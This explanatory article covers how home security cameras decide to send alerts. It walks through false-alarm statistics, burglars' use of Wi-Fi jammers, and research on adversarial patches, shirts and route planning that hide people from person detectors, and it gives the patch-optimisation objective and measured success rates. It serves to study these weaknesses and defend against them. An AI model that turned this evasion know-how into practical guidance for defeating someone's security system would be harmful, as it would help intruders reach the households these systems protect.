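# Adversarial manipulation of cameras and motion sensors in home security systems, and why intrusions can go unflagged

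## How a home security system decides that someone is there

A home security system monitors a house for intruders and alerts someone when it detects one. For decades, these systems used door switches and heat sensors in hallways, connected to a siren or a telephone line. Many homes now also have cameras, which use software trained on example images. The software decides whether a moving shape is a person, a dog or a shadow, and whether to send an alert to the owner's phone.

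Adversarial manipulation means giving a home security system an input that somebody has crafted or altered to make the system decide wrongly. The input can be a printed pattern on a shirt, a disturbed radio signal or a set of doctored training images. Researchers have fooled person-detecting models this way many times, but mostly one model at a time. A home security system goes through several steps before a person learns of an intruder. Some use learned models and others are very simple, so a trick that beats one step may fail at the next. The trick may also be unnecessary, because the system would not have sent an alert anyway.

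### What the sensors measure

- A PIR sensor (passive infrared) reacts to changes in the heat radiation reaching it. Its lens divides the room into zones, so a warm body walking from one zone to the next makes the reading jump; the electronics ignore slow drifts, and the sensor cannot tell who or what moved.
- A camera or video doorbell measures light, usually with infrared lamps of its own at night. It is the only common sensor that yields a picture somebody can check later.
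- A door or window contact is a magnet beside a switch. When the door opens, the magnet moves away and the switch changes state.
- A radar sensor sends out microwaves and measures how the reflections change when something moves.
- Wi-Fi sensing infers movement from the way people change the radio signals between wireless devices, such as a router and a smart speaker.

An attacker can deceive the heat and radio sensors too, though by different physical means from those that work on a camera.

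Home cameras have spread fast. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults by the review site Reviews.org, in which 39% had a video doorbell, about a third an outdoor camera and 24% an indoor one. Only 17% had smart door or window sensors, although that question probably leaves out older wired contacts. *New consumer research highlights rising interest in security services*, from the market research firm Parks Associates, gives a lower figure for cameras, with a smart camera in 33% of US internet households and professional monitoring in 19%. Households with a networked camera or doorbell but no alarm system are the group to watch, because they have no alarm panel as a backup if the camera fails to send an alert. Their share doubled from 7% in 2022 to 14% in 2025, or about 17 million homes, according to Parks Associates' *The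 Smart Money*.

Use of AI detection is harder to estimate because these surveys count devices and subscriptions, but subscriptions give a rough minimum. *Receiving Person and Package Alerts with Smart Alerts*, a help page from Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, lists person alerts as a feature for subscribers. Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion* likewise says that identifying different kinds of activity requires a paid plan. In August 2026, Parks Associates (2026) found that 49% of US internet households had at least one smart home device, and a release later that month from Parks Associates (2026) reported that 19% of device owners paid for a video service. Multiplying these figures gives about 9% of internet households. The true share is probably higher, because some recorders detect people without a fee and some monitored alarm packages include the feature.

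### From a movement to a message

If someone climbs into a back garden at two in the morning, a battery-powered camera above the door is probably in standby, because continuous filming would drain it. A sensor that uses less power has to turn it on. *PiBase* (2021) describes a prototype, built on a hobbyist's single-board computer, in which only the PIR sensor runs all the time. When the sensor detects motion, the camera starts and takes ten pictures, two seconds apart. If the sensor misses an intruder, the camera takes no pictures, so no later step can correct the mistake.

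Other designs use the camera itself to detect the motion that wakes the system. The home-surveillance demonstration in *Millimeter-Scale Ultra-Low-Power Imaging System for Intelligent Edge Monitoring* (2022) takes one 32-by-20-pixel frame a second and compares frames for movement. If something moved, a neural network checks the small frame for a person. If it finds one, the device takes a full-size picture, and a second network looks for a face in it. If either network finds nothing, the device goes back to waiting. Each stage saves power by discarding most of what the previous stage passed on, so if the motion check or the first network misses an intruder, the system neither sends an alert nor takes a full-size picture.

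The person detector is a learned model that draws boxes around people in an image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the contents of the box resemble the people in the training images. A box scored 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten, and the score doesn't indicate whether the person lives there. Smaller devices skip the boxes. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023) describes a 10-millimetre module that takes a greyscale picture every second, shrinks it to 96 by 96 pixels and passes a single probability to the main processor. The picture stays inside the module, which is good for privacy but leaves the rest of the system with nothing to check the probability against. A microcontroller prototype in *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (2026) outputs only yes or no.

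The system then compares the confidence score with a fixed alert threshold and stays silent if the score is lower. Frigate, an open-source recorder that people run on a computer at home, uses two thresholds. In the example for people in Frigate's *object filters*, a single detection has to score 0.5 before the software starts to follow the person, and the median of the scores collected so far has to reach 0.7 before the software accepts the person as real. Frigate's *Reducing false positives* describes a case with stricter numbers, a minimum of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.85. The third frame scores 0.85, but the median is still 0.7, so the software does not accept the person until the fourth frame. Using the median prevents one good frame from raising an alert by itself, and it also allows the software to detect a person who scores badly in one frame but well in the others.

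The detection then passes through filters that the owner set, usually months earlier and for some other reason. Zones limit alerts to part of the picture. Ring's *Using Motion Zones for Cameras and Doorbells* describes up to three zones per device and recommends them for reducing unwanted alerts, such as those from passing cars. Frigate's *Available Objects* also describes limits on the size and shape of a detection's bounding box, and masks that discard a detection if the bottom centre of its box falls in an excluded area. Schedules silence a camera for certain hours. None of these rules is learned, and each can discard a correct detection.

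If the event passes the earlier stages, the system sends a notification, but this step can also fail. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a prototype that captures a frame, detects objects, applies trigger rules and then has a language model write the alert as a sentence. Some commercial cameras now offer written alerts like these too. The model writes slowly, so events wait in a queue, and when the queue is full the software drops new events without telling anyone. This is a sensible way to keep the detector running, but a burst of harmless events could fill the queue and cause the software to drop a real intrusion. Ring suggests that owners who receive no alerts check for more ordinary causes: a switched-off toggle, a badly drawn zone, low sensitivity, a forgotten schedule or a lost Wi-Fi connection.

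Recording and notifying are separate decisions. In Ring's *Smart Alerts*, motion that the software does not recognise as a person has one setting for recording and another for notification. A camera can therefore film an intruder, label him "other motion" and store the clip without notifying anyone.

The last link in the chain is a person. With a camera alone, that person is the owner with a phone, and with professional monitoring it is an operator. According to *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for American police forces, the operator calls the owner, then calls the police if nobody answers or the person who answers gives the wrong code.

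The only learned parts of the system are the person detector, a face or activity model in some products, and sometimes a model that interprets radar or Wi-Fi signals. These models can run in the camera, on a recorder in the house or on the maker's servers. *Real-time Human Detection Model for Edge Devices* (2021) lists connection loss, server failure and hacking as added risks of relying on servers over the internet. Running the models at home avoids most of these risks but limits computing power. In the 2026 prototype with written alerts, a dedicated chip took 85 to 150 milliseconds per frame, while an ordinary processor running a comparable small model took about two seconds. An intruder who crosses the view in three seconds would appear in about 20 to 35 analysed frames on the chip and in one or two on the processor.

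### Two errors and one dial

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real person whom the system does not report, and a false alarm, or false positive, is an alert with no intruder behind it. Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed detections but adds false alarms, because the scores of people overlap with those of everything else. A person facing the camera in daylight may score 0.95, but the same person crouching in the dark may score only 0.6, and so may a coat on a washing line. A threshold of 0.5 would alert the owner to both the crouching person and the coat, while a threshold of 0.7 would alert the owner to neither. Frigate's documentation gives the same warning about its own setting, which lets false detections through if it is too low and keeps real objects from ever scoring enough to count if it is too high. Only a better model, a better picture or a second sensor can move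 the two groups of scores apart.

The same tradeoff between false alerts and missed events applies one step earlier, in the motion trigger. Ring tells owners that lowering motion sensitivity reduces false alerts by shortening the detection range, and that they should raise the sensitivity if the device misses events.

The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower a person's score to go undetected. If the threshold is 0.7, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.65 is enough, as long as it stays below 0.7. The crouching figure in the dark already scores below the threshold without any attack.

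Frigate's *Glossary* counts a dog labelled as a person as a false positive, but not a real person in a part of the picture that the owner wanted to ignore. To the household, however, a notification about the postman is also a false alarm. Most people who walk past a front door are harmless, and a flawless person detector would report every one of them. Better detection therefore cannot solve a large part of the false-alarm problem, so systems use zones, schedules and thresholds to reduce unwanted alerts.

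### Why silence is attractive

Police records show that false burglar alarms far outnumber real ones. Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* reports about 13,000 burglar alarm calls from monitoring companies in 2023. Officers could connect less than 4% of them with a crime that led to an arrest or a written report. The share was smaller in Pittsburgh, where CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* reports nearly 9,100 calls in the same year, with 39 police reports and six cases involving a real alarm, a break-in under way or a suspect nearby. Atherton Police Department's *2024 Annual Report*, from a wealthy Californian town of about 7,000 people, lists 1,408 home alarms. Officers went to 804 of them and found a crime in progress at two. The three forces define a valid alarm differently, which probably explains some of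 the variation, but at least 96% of the calls were false under every definition. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gave a similar range of 94 to 98% using data from the early 2000s.

These numbers describe monitored alarm systems, many of them built on door contacts and PIR sensors, so they should not be read as the error rate of an AI camera. They are also a weaker measure of equipment quality than they seem, because burglaries are rare. If a house is burgled once in fifty years, and its alarm never misses a burglary but goes off by mistake once a year, it will produce fifty false alarms and one true one in that time, so 98% of its alarms will be false.

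An alarm industry spokesman in PR Newswire's *exploding the 98 myth about burglar alarms* argues that the 98% figure applies only to a small percentage of problem systems. Some systems surely cause more trouble than others. But SecurityInfoWatch's *The Smart Money* cites a 2021 Parks Associates survey in which about 62% of security system owners had a false alarm in a year, which is hard to explain by a few bad installations.

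Seattle bills alarm companies for false calls, and the companies commonly pass the charge on to their customers. The city's police no longer respond to a motion or sensor signal alone; they require audio, video, a panic button or an eyewitness. This rule makes the camera more important, since a clip that shows a person can now determine whether police respond.

People also start to ignore alarms that are usually false. This habit, called alarm fatigue, affects professionals too. A police lieutenant told Claims Journal (2013) that false alarms "can tend to make officers complacent". That is one officer's opinion, but an owner who gets fifteen notifications a day about cats and couriers has the same reason to dismiss them, and can quickly reduce them in the settings menu. Makers also have a reason to limit alerts, because a false alert annoys a customer immediately, while a missed intruder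 is rare and may never come to the maker's attention.

Nobody is billed when an alarm fails to sound, and police do not log the failure. Atherton had 30 burglaries in 2024 and two valid alarms with a crime in progress, but a miss rate cannot be calculated from these figures. Some of the burgled properties may have had no alarm, and the two valid alarms would not include cases where the burglars left before the patrol arrived.

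### What counts as an unflagged intrusion

An unflagged intrusion is an entry by an intruder for which no alert reaches anyone in time to act, even if the system recorded it. This includes cases where a notification goes unread or the owner finds the clip only the next morning.

An alert has to come quickly if police are to arrive during a burglary. Police and insurance groups in Australia estimate that most burglaries are over within five minutes, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Atherton's officers took 5 minutes 10 seconds on average to reach calls in the class that includes home alarms, which is fast. In Denver, the response to property and quality-of-life calls took more than 34 minutes in 2022, SecurityInfoWatch reports. A late alert may still help an owner shout through a doorbell speaker or warn a child upstairs, but it will rarely bring the police while the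 intruder is inside.

The following figures are hypothetical and only show how the steps combine. Each is the chance that a real intruder passes a step, given that he passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying them gives the chance that he passes every step.

| Step | Kind of step | Chance of passing | Still in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trigger wakes the camera | Usually a fixed rule | 0.98 | 98.0% |
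| The detector's score clears the alert threshold | Learned model, then a fixed rule | 0.95 | 93.1% |
| Zone and schedule filters let the event through | Fixed rules | 0.98 | 91.2% |
| The notification arrives | Network and app | 0.97 | 88.5% |
| The owner looks in time | Human | 0.60 | 53.1% |

Even when every technical step works at least 95% of the time, the system sends no alert for between 11 and 12 of every 100 intrusions. If the owner looks at 60% of alerts, about 35 more produce an alert that nobody reads in time. Somebody therefore sees about 53% of intrusions, and the other 47% go unflagged, mostly because of unread alerts.

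If a crafted pattern cut the probability of success at the detector's step from 0.95 to 0.10 and changed nothing else, the system would send an alert for about 9% of intrusions, and the owner would see alerts for between 5 and 6%. This calculation assumes a single camera with one chance to detect the intruder. A second camera, or a door contact that sounds a siren without using a model, would add another route to an alert that an attack on the detector would not block.

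## Ordinary misses, deception and sabotage told apart

An intrusion can go unflagged for five different reasons. The owner can't tell them apart from their phone, because in all five cases no message arrives. The reasons differ in which part of the system fails and what an investigator could find afterwards.

| Cause | What fails | Likely trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model error | The model gives a visible person too low a score, though nobody has interfered | A normal clip, if the camera recorded; the same model misses the person again on replay |
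| Adversarial example | The model, because somebody crafted the input to fool it | A clip that shows the disguise or pattern |
| Deception of the sensor's physics | The measurement, before any model receives it | A washed-out picture, or a reading that disagrees with another sensor |
| Corruption of the model or its data | The model, which somebody altered in advance | A normal clip in which a clean copy of the model finds the person |
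| Sabotage | The power, the radio link or the device itself | A gap in the recording or an "offline" notice |

The traces follow from how the parts work, and real cases will be less clear. A missing clip is the hardest trace to interpret. The PIR sensor may have failed to wake the camera, someone may have deceived that sensor, or the Wi-Fi may have gone down, whether or not a burglar caused it.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes some of the same distinctions in its classification of attacks on machine learning. It separates evasion, which changes the input to a trained model, from poisoning, which tampers with the model or its data during training (backdoors are one kind). It does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, and it leaves attacks on the surrounding equipment to conventional cybersecurity. An attack that cuts a camera's connection, for example, can't be fixed by improving the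 model.

### Four hard cases

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err, however ordinary it looks. NIST's definition is narrower, because it requires the altered input to stay similar to the original. The broader definition suits burglary better, since a burglar doesn't have to keep his appearance nearly unchanged. He needs the software not to send an alert, and any label other than "person" may be enough for that.

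If a neighbour crosses the drive in the rain behind an umbrella and the detector misses her, that is an ordinary error. If a burglar holds the same umbrella at the same angle to hide from the camera, the picture is identical, but it counts as an adversarial example under the intent definition. The remedy in both cases is more training pictures of people with umbrellas, or a second camera that films from another side.

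A person who walks up the drive inside a cardboard box also intends to deceive the detector, but whether the detector has made a mistake is debatable, because no part of a person is visible. More training pictures of people would help little. An alert for any movement at night would catch the box, unless the owner had turned off notifications for "other motion". *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) separates disguises that people design by hand from patterns that a computer optimises, and judges that the handmade ones usually work only on simpler software. That judgement is about masks, scarves and make-up, though, and even a very good detector can't find a person whose whole body is covered by a box.

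If someone goes undetected because he happened to walk where the detector is weak, that is an ordinary miss. If he chose the route because the detector is weak there, his intent is adversarial, but he is still exploiting an ordinary weakness of the model. Moving the camera would help, but a defence that looks for suspicious patterns would not, because there is no pattern to find.

A shirt with a pattern that a computer optimised to defeat a detector is clearly adversarial. This is true even if the wearer bought it as a fashion item and doesn't know what it does, because the designer intended that effect.

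The choice of remedy depends less on whether a failure is labelled an ordinary miss, deception or sabotage than on whether the attacker can respond to the remedy. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect examples of the trick and train on them. This mostly applies to umbrellas and weak spots. But if the attacker can optimise a pattern again against the updated model, a defence that stops earlier patterns may fail against new ones.

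### What the attacker knows about the model

Repeating the optimisation requires some access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, and in the strictest version its training data as well, so he can calculate which changes to an image would lower the confidence score most. In a black-box attack, he lacks this knowledge but may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, although Gilmer and colleagues note that some settings also limit the number of tries. An outsider can learn very little from a home camera, usually only whether it sent an alert, and a stranger on the pavement does not learn even that.

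An attacker can get round this problem through transfer, which means optimising a pattern on a model he has and hoping it also works on the one in the camera. Nguyen and colleagues regard transfer as the reason black-box attacks are a real physical threat. They also note that a worn pattern has to survive loss of detail in printing, changing light, folding as the wearer moves, and different cameras, distances and angles. A homeowner therefore can't conclude much from a white-box success in a laboratory until somebody has measured how well the pattern transfers.

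### How detectors score people who are not hiding

Any claim about an attack needs a baseline, because detectors also miss people who have done nothing to avoid them. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) measured how confidence scores change with a person's position. They filmed a person standing still for a minute at each combination of three distances, eight body angles and three camera heights, repeating this in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and indoors. For each minute of film, they averaged the scores of all the boxes a detector labelled "person".

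The table gives their night results for two detectors from the 2010s, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with the camera 1.8 metres above the ground. The paired figures are for opposite directions, either front and back or left and right.

| Distance | Faster R-CNN, front and back | Faster R-CNN, side-on | YOLOv3, front and back | YOLOv3, side-on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 m | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.35, 0.35 |
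| 5 m | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.57 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.92 |
| 10 m | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.57, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.72 |

With an alert threshold of 0.7, Faster R-CNN's average for a person standing side-on 5 metres away without sunlight would be too low to raise an alert. By day, the angle made little difference, and its averages stayed between 0.99 and 1.0 in every position. YOLOv3 had trouble in daylight too. Its average was 0.0 in the morning with the camera at 1.8 metres and the person side-on at 10 metres, presumably because it drew no person box for the whole minute. A newer design is not necessarily safer. The average for DiffusionDet, from 2023, fell from 0.97 to 0.42 and 0.45 when the person turned side-on at 5 metres at night.

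Greater distance did not always lower the score. At night, with the camera at a height of 2.4 metres, Faster R-CNN scored 1.0 at every angle when the person was 10 metres away, but as low as 0.64 when the person was 2.5 metres away. The person always stood upright, so the experiment did not test crouching or crawling, which a burglar might well do.

Average scores don't measure miss rates, because a frame without a person box adds nothing to the average. The paper's closest measure of a miss rate comes from a separate test on street footage. In each sampled frame, the detector SSD picked out one person, and another detector scored a hit if it drew a box overlapping that person. Faster R-CNN missed 7% of these people on average. In recordings from Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing, it missed 3% and 6% in two daytime videos, 13% in the evening, and 7% and 10% in two night videos. RTMDet, a detector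 from 2022, missed 51% overall, and SSD missed 82%.

SSD's result is strange because an SSD also chose the people to be found. The most likely explanation is that many boxes scored too low to count. The paper's countermeasure divides each score by the average score for that part of the picture, which raises scores in weak areas but can't create a box where the detector drew none. With this change, SSD's misses fell from 82% to 28%, while its false positives rose from 5% to 19%, so a large part of its miss rate depended on where the threshold was set.

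### Choosing a route instead of a pattern

Shams and colleagues then asked whether a pedestrian in ordinary clothes could deliberately use the weak areas. They took 17 recordings of about four hours each from fixed cameras at Shibuya Crossing, on Broadway in New York and on Castro Street in San Francisco. They ran five detectors on one frame every two seconds and mapped the average confidence score of the people detected at each point in the picture. They then used a route-finding program to look for the path with the lowest maximum score. For each map, they compared 100 such paths between randomly chosen points with direct routes and random wandering.

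On Faster R-CNN's maps, the highest score along a route averaged 0.80 for direct paths and 0.71 for planned ones. The average score along the whole route fell from 0.59 on direct paths to 0.52 on planned ones. The paper's headline figure for this average is a drop of 0.13, but that compares planned paths with random wandering, which makes the benefit look larger than it is for someone who would otherwise walk directly from the gate to the back door. On RTMDet's maps, the highest score fell from 0.45 to 0.39. The countermeasure raised the highest score on Faster R-CNN's planned paths from 0.71 to 0.80, but each map works only for one camera position, one kind of light and one detector, and the paper does not claim that the countermeasure stops crafted patterns.

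The gains are modest, and nobody walked the planned routes to test whether a detector would miss them. The pedestrian would also need to get footage from the camera and know which detector processes it. That is plausible for a street camera that streams to the internet, but much less so for a private camera above a garage. A front path also offers few alternative routes.

The stationary tests are more worrying for a homeowner. Turning side-on at night lowered Faster R-CNN's score by up to 0.45, five times the average benefit of route planning, and an intruder could do it without knowing that the camera was there. Attackers can therefore benefit from a detector's weaknesses without wearing a pattern, though they can't rely on those weaknesses. A test of an adversarial shirt also needs a plain shirt for comparison, at the same distance and angle and in the same light, because otherwise misses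 that would have happened anyway could be attributed to the pattern.

### What burglars have done

Police accounts of burglars who defeat cameras mostly describe sabotage, particularly with jammers, which block the radio link a wireless camera depends on. The Star's *Thieves are using WiFi jammers to break into people's homes* (2024) reports a Los Angeles police warning about a group in the Wilshire area, after similar warnings in Minnesota and Connecticut the year before. In Florham Park, New Jersey, police believed a jammer knocked out a homeowner's cameras and mobile phone service during an attempted burglary (Keating, *Police in New Jersey say burglars are using Wi-Fi jammers*, 2024).

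The most detailed case concerns break-ins at five Massachusetts homes in June and July 2025. CBS News' *Thieves used hidden cameras, Wi-Fi jammers to target Massachusetts homeowners for break-ins* reports that prosecutors have charged three men, who allegedly put trackers on the families' cars, hid cameras in their yards and used jammers against whatever security systems the victims "may have had", so it is unclear whether any alarm or camera failed. There is stronger evidence that the group had jammers. Boston 25 News' *New York men charged in Middlesex County home break-ins* reports that detectives found them when they searched the group's rented house near Baltimore on 1 March 2026. In the accounts published so far, no court has tested the charges.

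In May 2026, officials in Southern California announced seven arrests from three incidents. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *High-tech burglary rings target SoCal homes* lists a jammer among the items officers found on three of the suspects. In another of the incidents, a homeowner spotted an intruder on a security camera, which led to an arrest, so cameras can still help against these rings. The Los Angeles County sheriff recommended wired systems over wireless ones.

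Other reports are weaker evidence for home intrusions. The thefts in CBS News' *Vehicle break-ins across Pittsburgh area linked as suspects jam doorbell cameras* were from cars. Moneywise, a personal finance site, describes a burglary that left no footage. Police told the family that the suspects had "most likely" shut off the Wi-Fi. An ordinary dropout would leave the same gap, so missing footage proves little unless police also find a jammer or several devices failed at once. None of these accounts gives the share of burglaries that involve jamming. Moneywise puts US burglaries at 32,519 in January 2026 alone, so the documented cases are a tiny fraction of the total, though police surely miss some.

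None of the accounts mentions an adversarial pattern, but they came from searches for jamming cases. No comparable search covered burglars with printed patterns, so the accounts can't show that no burglar has used one. Police could also easily overlook a successful case, since they would see a burglary without an alert and perhaps someone in unusual clothing on the recording.

Such cases may still be rare, because an attacker can use a simpler method such as jamming. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker has an easier way to reach his goal than making a model err, research on adversarial examples may miss what matters most for that system's security. A jammer works without any knowledge of the person detector, and it stops a wireless camera from sending an alert even when the detector has correctly spotted someone.

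## Patterns that hide a person from a camera's detector

A printed pattern leaves the camera connected and recording, unlike a jammer, which cuts it off. The pattern only has to keep the detector's confidence that its wearer is a person below the alert threshold.

### How small changes move a score

A detector calculates its score from the brightness of the pixels. In the simplest version, it multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A standard formula then turns this score into a confidence between 0 and 1: confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

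Suppose a detector gives a person at the back door a raw score of 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.82. An attacker then changes 1,000 pixels by 0.01 each, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a difference hardly anyone comparing the two pictures would see. Each of these pixels has a weight of 0.2 or −0.2, and the attacker darkens the ones with positive weights and brightens the others. Each change lowers the raw score by 0.002, so together they lower it by 2, to −0.5. The confidence falls to about 0.38, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 sends no alert.

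The changes add up only because they all move the raw score in the same direction. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, most of the changes would cancel out, and the raw score would typically move by about 0.06. Ordinary camera noise is random in this way, so it rarely hides anyone.

Real detectors have millions of weights in many layers, but for small changes they behave much like the simple version. The calculation used to train a network also gives how much each pixel affects the score. The attacks in this section rely on it, so they start as white-box attacks.

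Detectors score many candidate boxes, which makes them harder to fool. YOLOv2, a popular detector from 2017, scores five boxes at each point of a coarse grid, or 845 boxes for a picture 416 pixels square. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that the software keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap and discards the rest. If a pattern suppresses only the best box, the next best takes its place, so the pattern has to suppress every box around the person at once.

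### The calculation behind a patch

An intruder can't make faint changes to a whole picture, because he doesn't control the wall behind him and a change of 1% would disappear in the camera's noise. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) rules them out as a physical attack for this reason. An adversarial patch is visible to people and covers only a small area, but it can change that area without limit. In the example above, changing 20 pixels by 0.5 each lowers the raw score by the same 2, and changing 50 pixels lowers the confidence to 0.03.

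Most of the patterns below come from some version of the same calculation. A program looks for the patch P that makes this total as small as possible:

average over I and t of [highest person score in I with t(P) pasted on] + α × N(P) + β × V(P)

- I is a photograph of people, and t is a random transformation, such as a slight turn or a change of size or brightness. The program applies t to the patch and pastes the result onto each person.
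- The highest person score belongs to the box most likely to raise an alert. If this score is below the threshold, so are all the others.
- N(P) is a penalty for unprintable colours. For each pixel of the patch, the program measures the distance to the nearest colour that a printer can produce, and adds up these distances.
- V(P) is a penalty for roughness, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Printers and cameras reproduce fine speckle badly, so a pattern that depends on it would probably fail once printed.
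- α and β set how much the two penalties count.

The program begins with a patch of random colours. It pastes the patch onto a batch of photographs, runs the detector, works out which way to change each patch pixel and repeats, without altering the detector.

Averaging over many images and transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation, makes the patch usable outside the computer. For example, one patch might lower the score to 0.1 in one exact position but leave it at 0.8 in nine others, for an average of 0.73. A second patch that lowers the score to 0.35 in all ten positions has a much better average. With a threshold of 0.5, the second patch hides the person every time, while the first succeeds once in ten. An attacker who optimised for a single photograph would get the first kind, which would stop working as soon as he took a step. Even with averaging, the patch is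 only made to tolerate the kinds of change that the program has simulated.

Wu and colleagues use a variant that penalises every score above a cut-off instead of only the highest. This makes sense because many other boxes can replace the best one, and it spends no effort on boxes that already score far too low for a detection.

### The Leuven patch

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented the first physical attack on person detection, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). The researchers, from a university group in Leuven, Belgium, optimised a patch about 40 centimetres square against the YOLOv2 detector. They suggested that intruders could sneak past a camera by holding a small cardboard plate in front of their bodies.

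YOLOv2 gives each box one score for whether it contains any object and another for what kind of object it is. The group tried lowering the object score, the person score and the product of the two. They pasted the patches onto test photographs of pedestrians and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4.

| What the photographs carried | Recall |
| --- | --- |
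| No patch | 100% |
| A patch of random noise | 87.14% |
| A patch that lowers the person score | 77.58% |
| A patch that lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| A patch that lowers the object score | 26.46% |

Thys and colleagues treated the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the correct answers, so it necessarily scored 100% on those photographs. A square of random noise hid about 13% of these people, presumably because it covers much of the torso. The best patch hid about 74%, so most of its effect came from the pattern. Lowering the person score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One of the patches aimed at both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

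All these figures come from patches pasted in by software. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. They judged that it worked "quite well" if held in the right position, but they did not count the frames in which it worked. They add that their patches do not transfer well to detectors with a completely different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

Wu and colleagues supplied the missing count. They took 630 photographs, some without a poster and the rest of people holding ten different posters at 15 locations, from two distances and at two heights. The optimised posters were better at hiding people than the plain and ordinary ones. Their best YOLOv2 pattern did poorly when held upside down as a control, although it covered the same area with the same colours. This is good evidence that the detector reacted to the specific pattern and not just to a bright rectangle on someone's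 chest.

The posters still fooled the detector less often than the same patches added to images in software. To find out why, Wu and colleagues printed 20 photographs of people, dressed them in paper patches like paper dolls and photographed the results. The dolls had no cloth to fold and their poses didn't change, yet the patches succeeded only slightly more often on them than on the large posters. The researchers concluded that most of the loss happens in the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. Home cameras also compress their images, so success rates measured with digitally pasted patches are probably too high for those cameras.

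### Shirts that fold

A shirt would attract less attention than a cardboard plate, but cloth folds whenever its wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this folding by filming people in a checkerboard shirt and tracking how the corners of the squares shifted between frames. Their program warped the pattern in similar ways during the optimisation, as one more kind of random transformation.

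They then filmed 24 test videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial shirt. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes, with a threshold of 0.7. The table shows the share of successful frames.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, pasted in | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, pasted in | Faster R-CNN, printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
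| Leuven method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without folding | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with folding | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Each row shows patterns tested on the detector they were optimised against. When Xu and colleagues tried a pattern made for one detector on the other, the success rate in software was only 10 to 13%. Optimising one pattern against both detectors gave 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, so an attacker can cover several models with one pattern, though it works less well on each than a pattern made for that model alone.

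The printed shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors, where the light varies more. With the camera straight ahead and one or two metres away, the rate was 63% for someone running on the spot, 53% for someone crouching and 32% for someone sitting, whose posture hides part of the print. The rate fell sharply once the wearer turned 30 degrees from the camera.

Wu and colleagues got the opposite result on folding. They also printed their patterns on shirts, and took 360 photographs at ten locations, from the front and from behind. The best designs evaded YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but did not work well against other detectors. The pattern optimised with simulated crumpling did worse than the one optimised without it. The most likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues measured how shirts fold, while Wu and colleagues used random distortions. A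 wider range of distortions makes it harder to find a good pattern, and the search may produce one that is mediocre under all of them.

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports that printed clothes had success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% when the wearer stood still and up to 77% when the wearer moved. These are best cases, whereas the much lower 57% from Xu and colleagues is an average over all their scenes. Digitally pasted patterns had a success rate of 86.56%, so the printed clothes apparently did better than the digital version when the wearer stood still.

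### Patterns that look like ordinary clothes

These early patterns are garish, and a neighbour might well remember them. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, limited the search to natural-looking pictures. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, such as one of a dog. Their program adjusted the numbers, rather than the pixels directly, until it found a dog picture that lowered the detector's score. A limit on the numbers kept the picture close to a real dog.

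Hu and colleagues surveyed 24 people, of whom 8.3% thought a Leuven pattern looked natural and 66.7% thought one of the new patches did. In a second survey, 100% thought a real dog photograph looked natural, and 62.5% thought a generated one did. The natural look weakened the attack, and the patches became more effective as the researchers relaxed the limit that kept them looking natural. The researchers suggest that detectors have already learned to ignore most things that appear in ordinary photographs, which presumably include dogs on shirts.

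They also tested a printed shirt about two metres from the camera, next to a person in plain clothes. The pattern was designed to fool the detector they used, a small model called YOLOv4-tiny. The detector found the plainly dressed person every time. It still found the wearer in about 24% of frames in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43 to 44% on grass and on a balcony.

They compared pasted patches with plain grey squares using average precision, a summary of detection quality in which a lower figure means a stronger attack. The dog patch reduced YOLOv4-tiny's average precision to 8.67%, compared with 64.74% for a grey square. On Faster R-CNN, the figures were 59.97% for the dog patch and 61.54% for the grey square, so nearly all of the patch's apparent effect on that detector came from covering part of the body.

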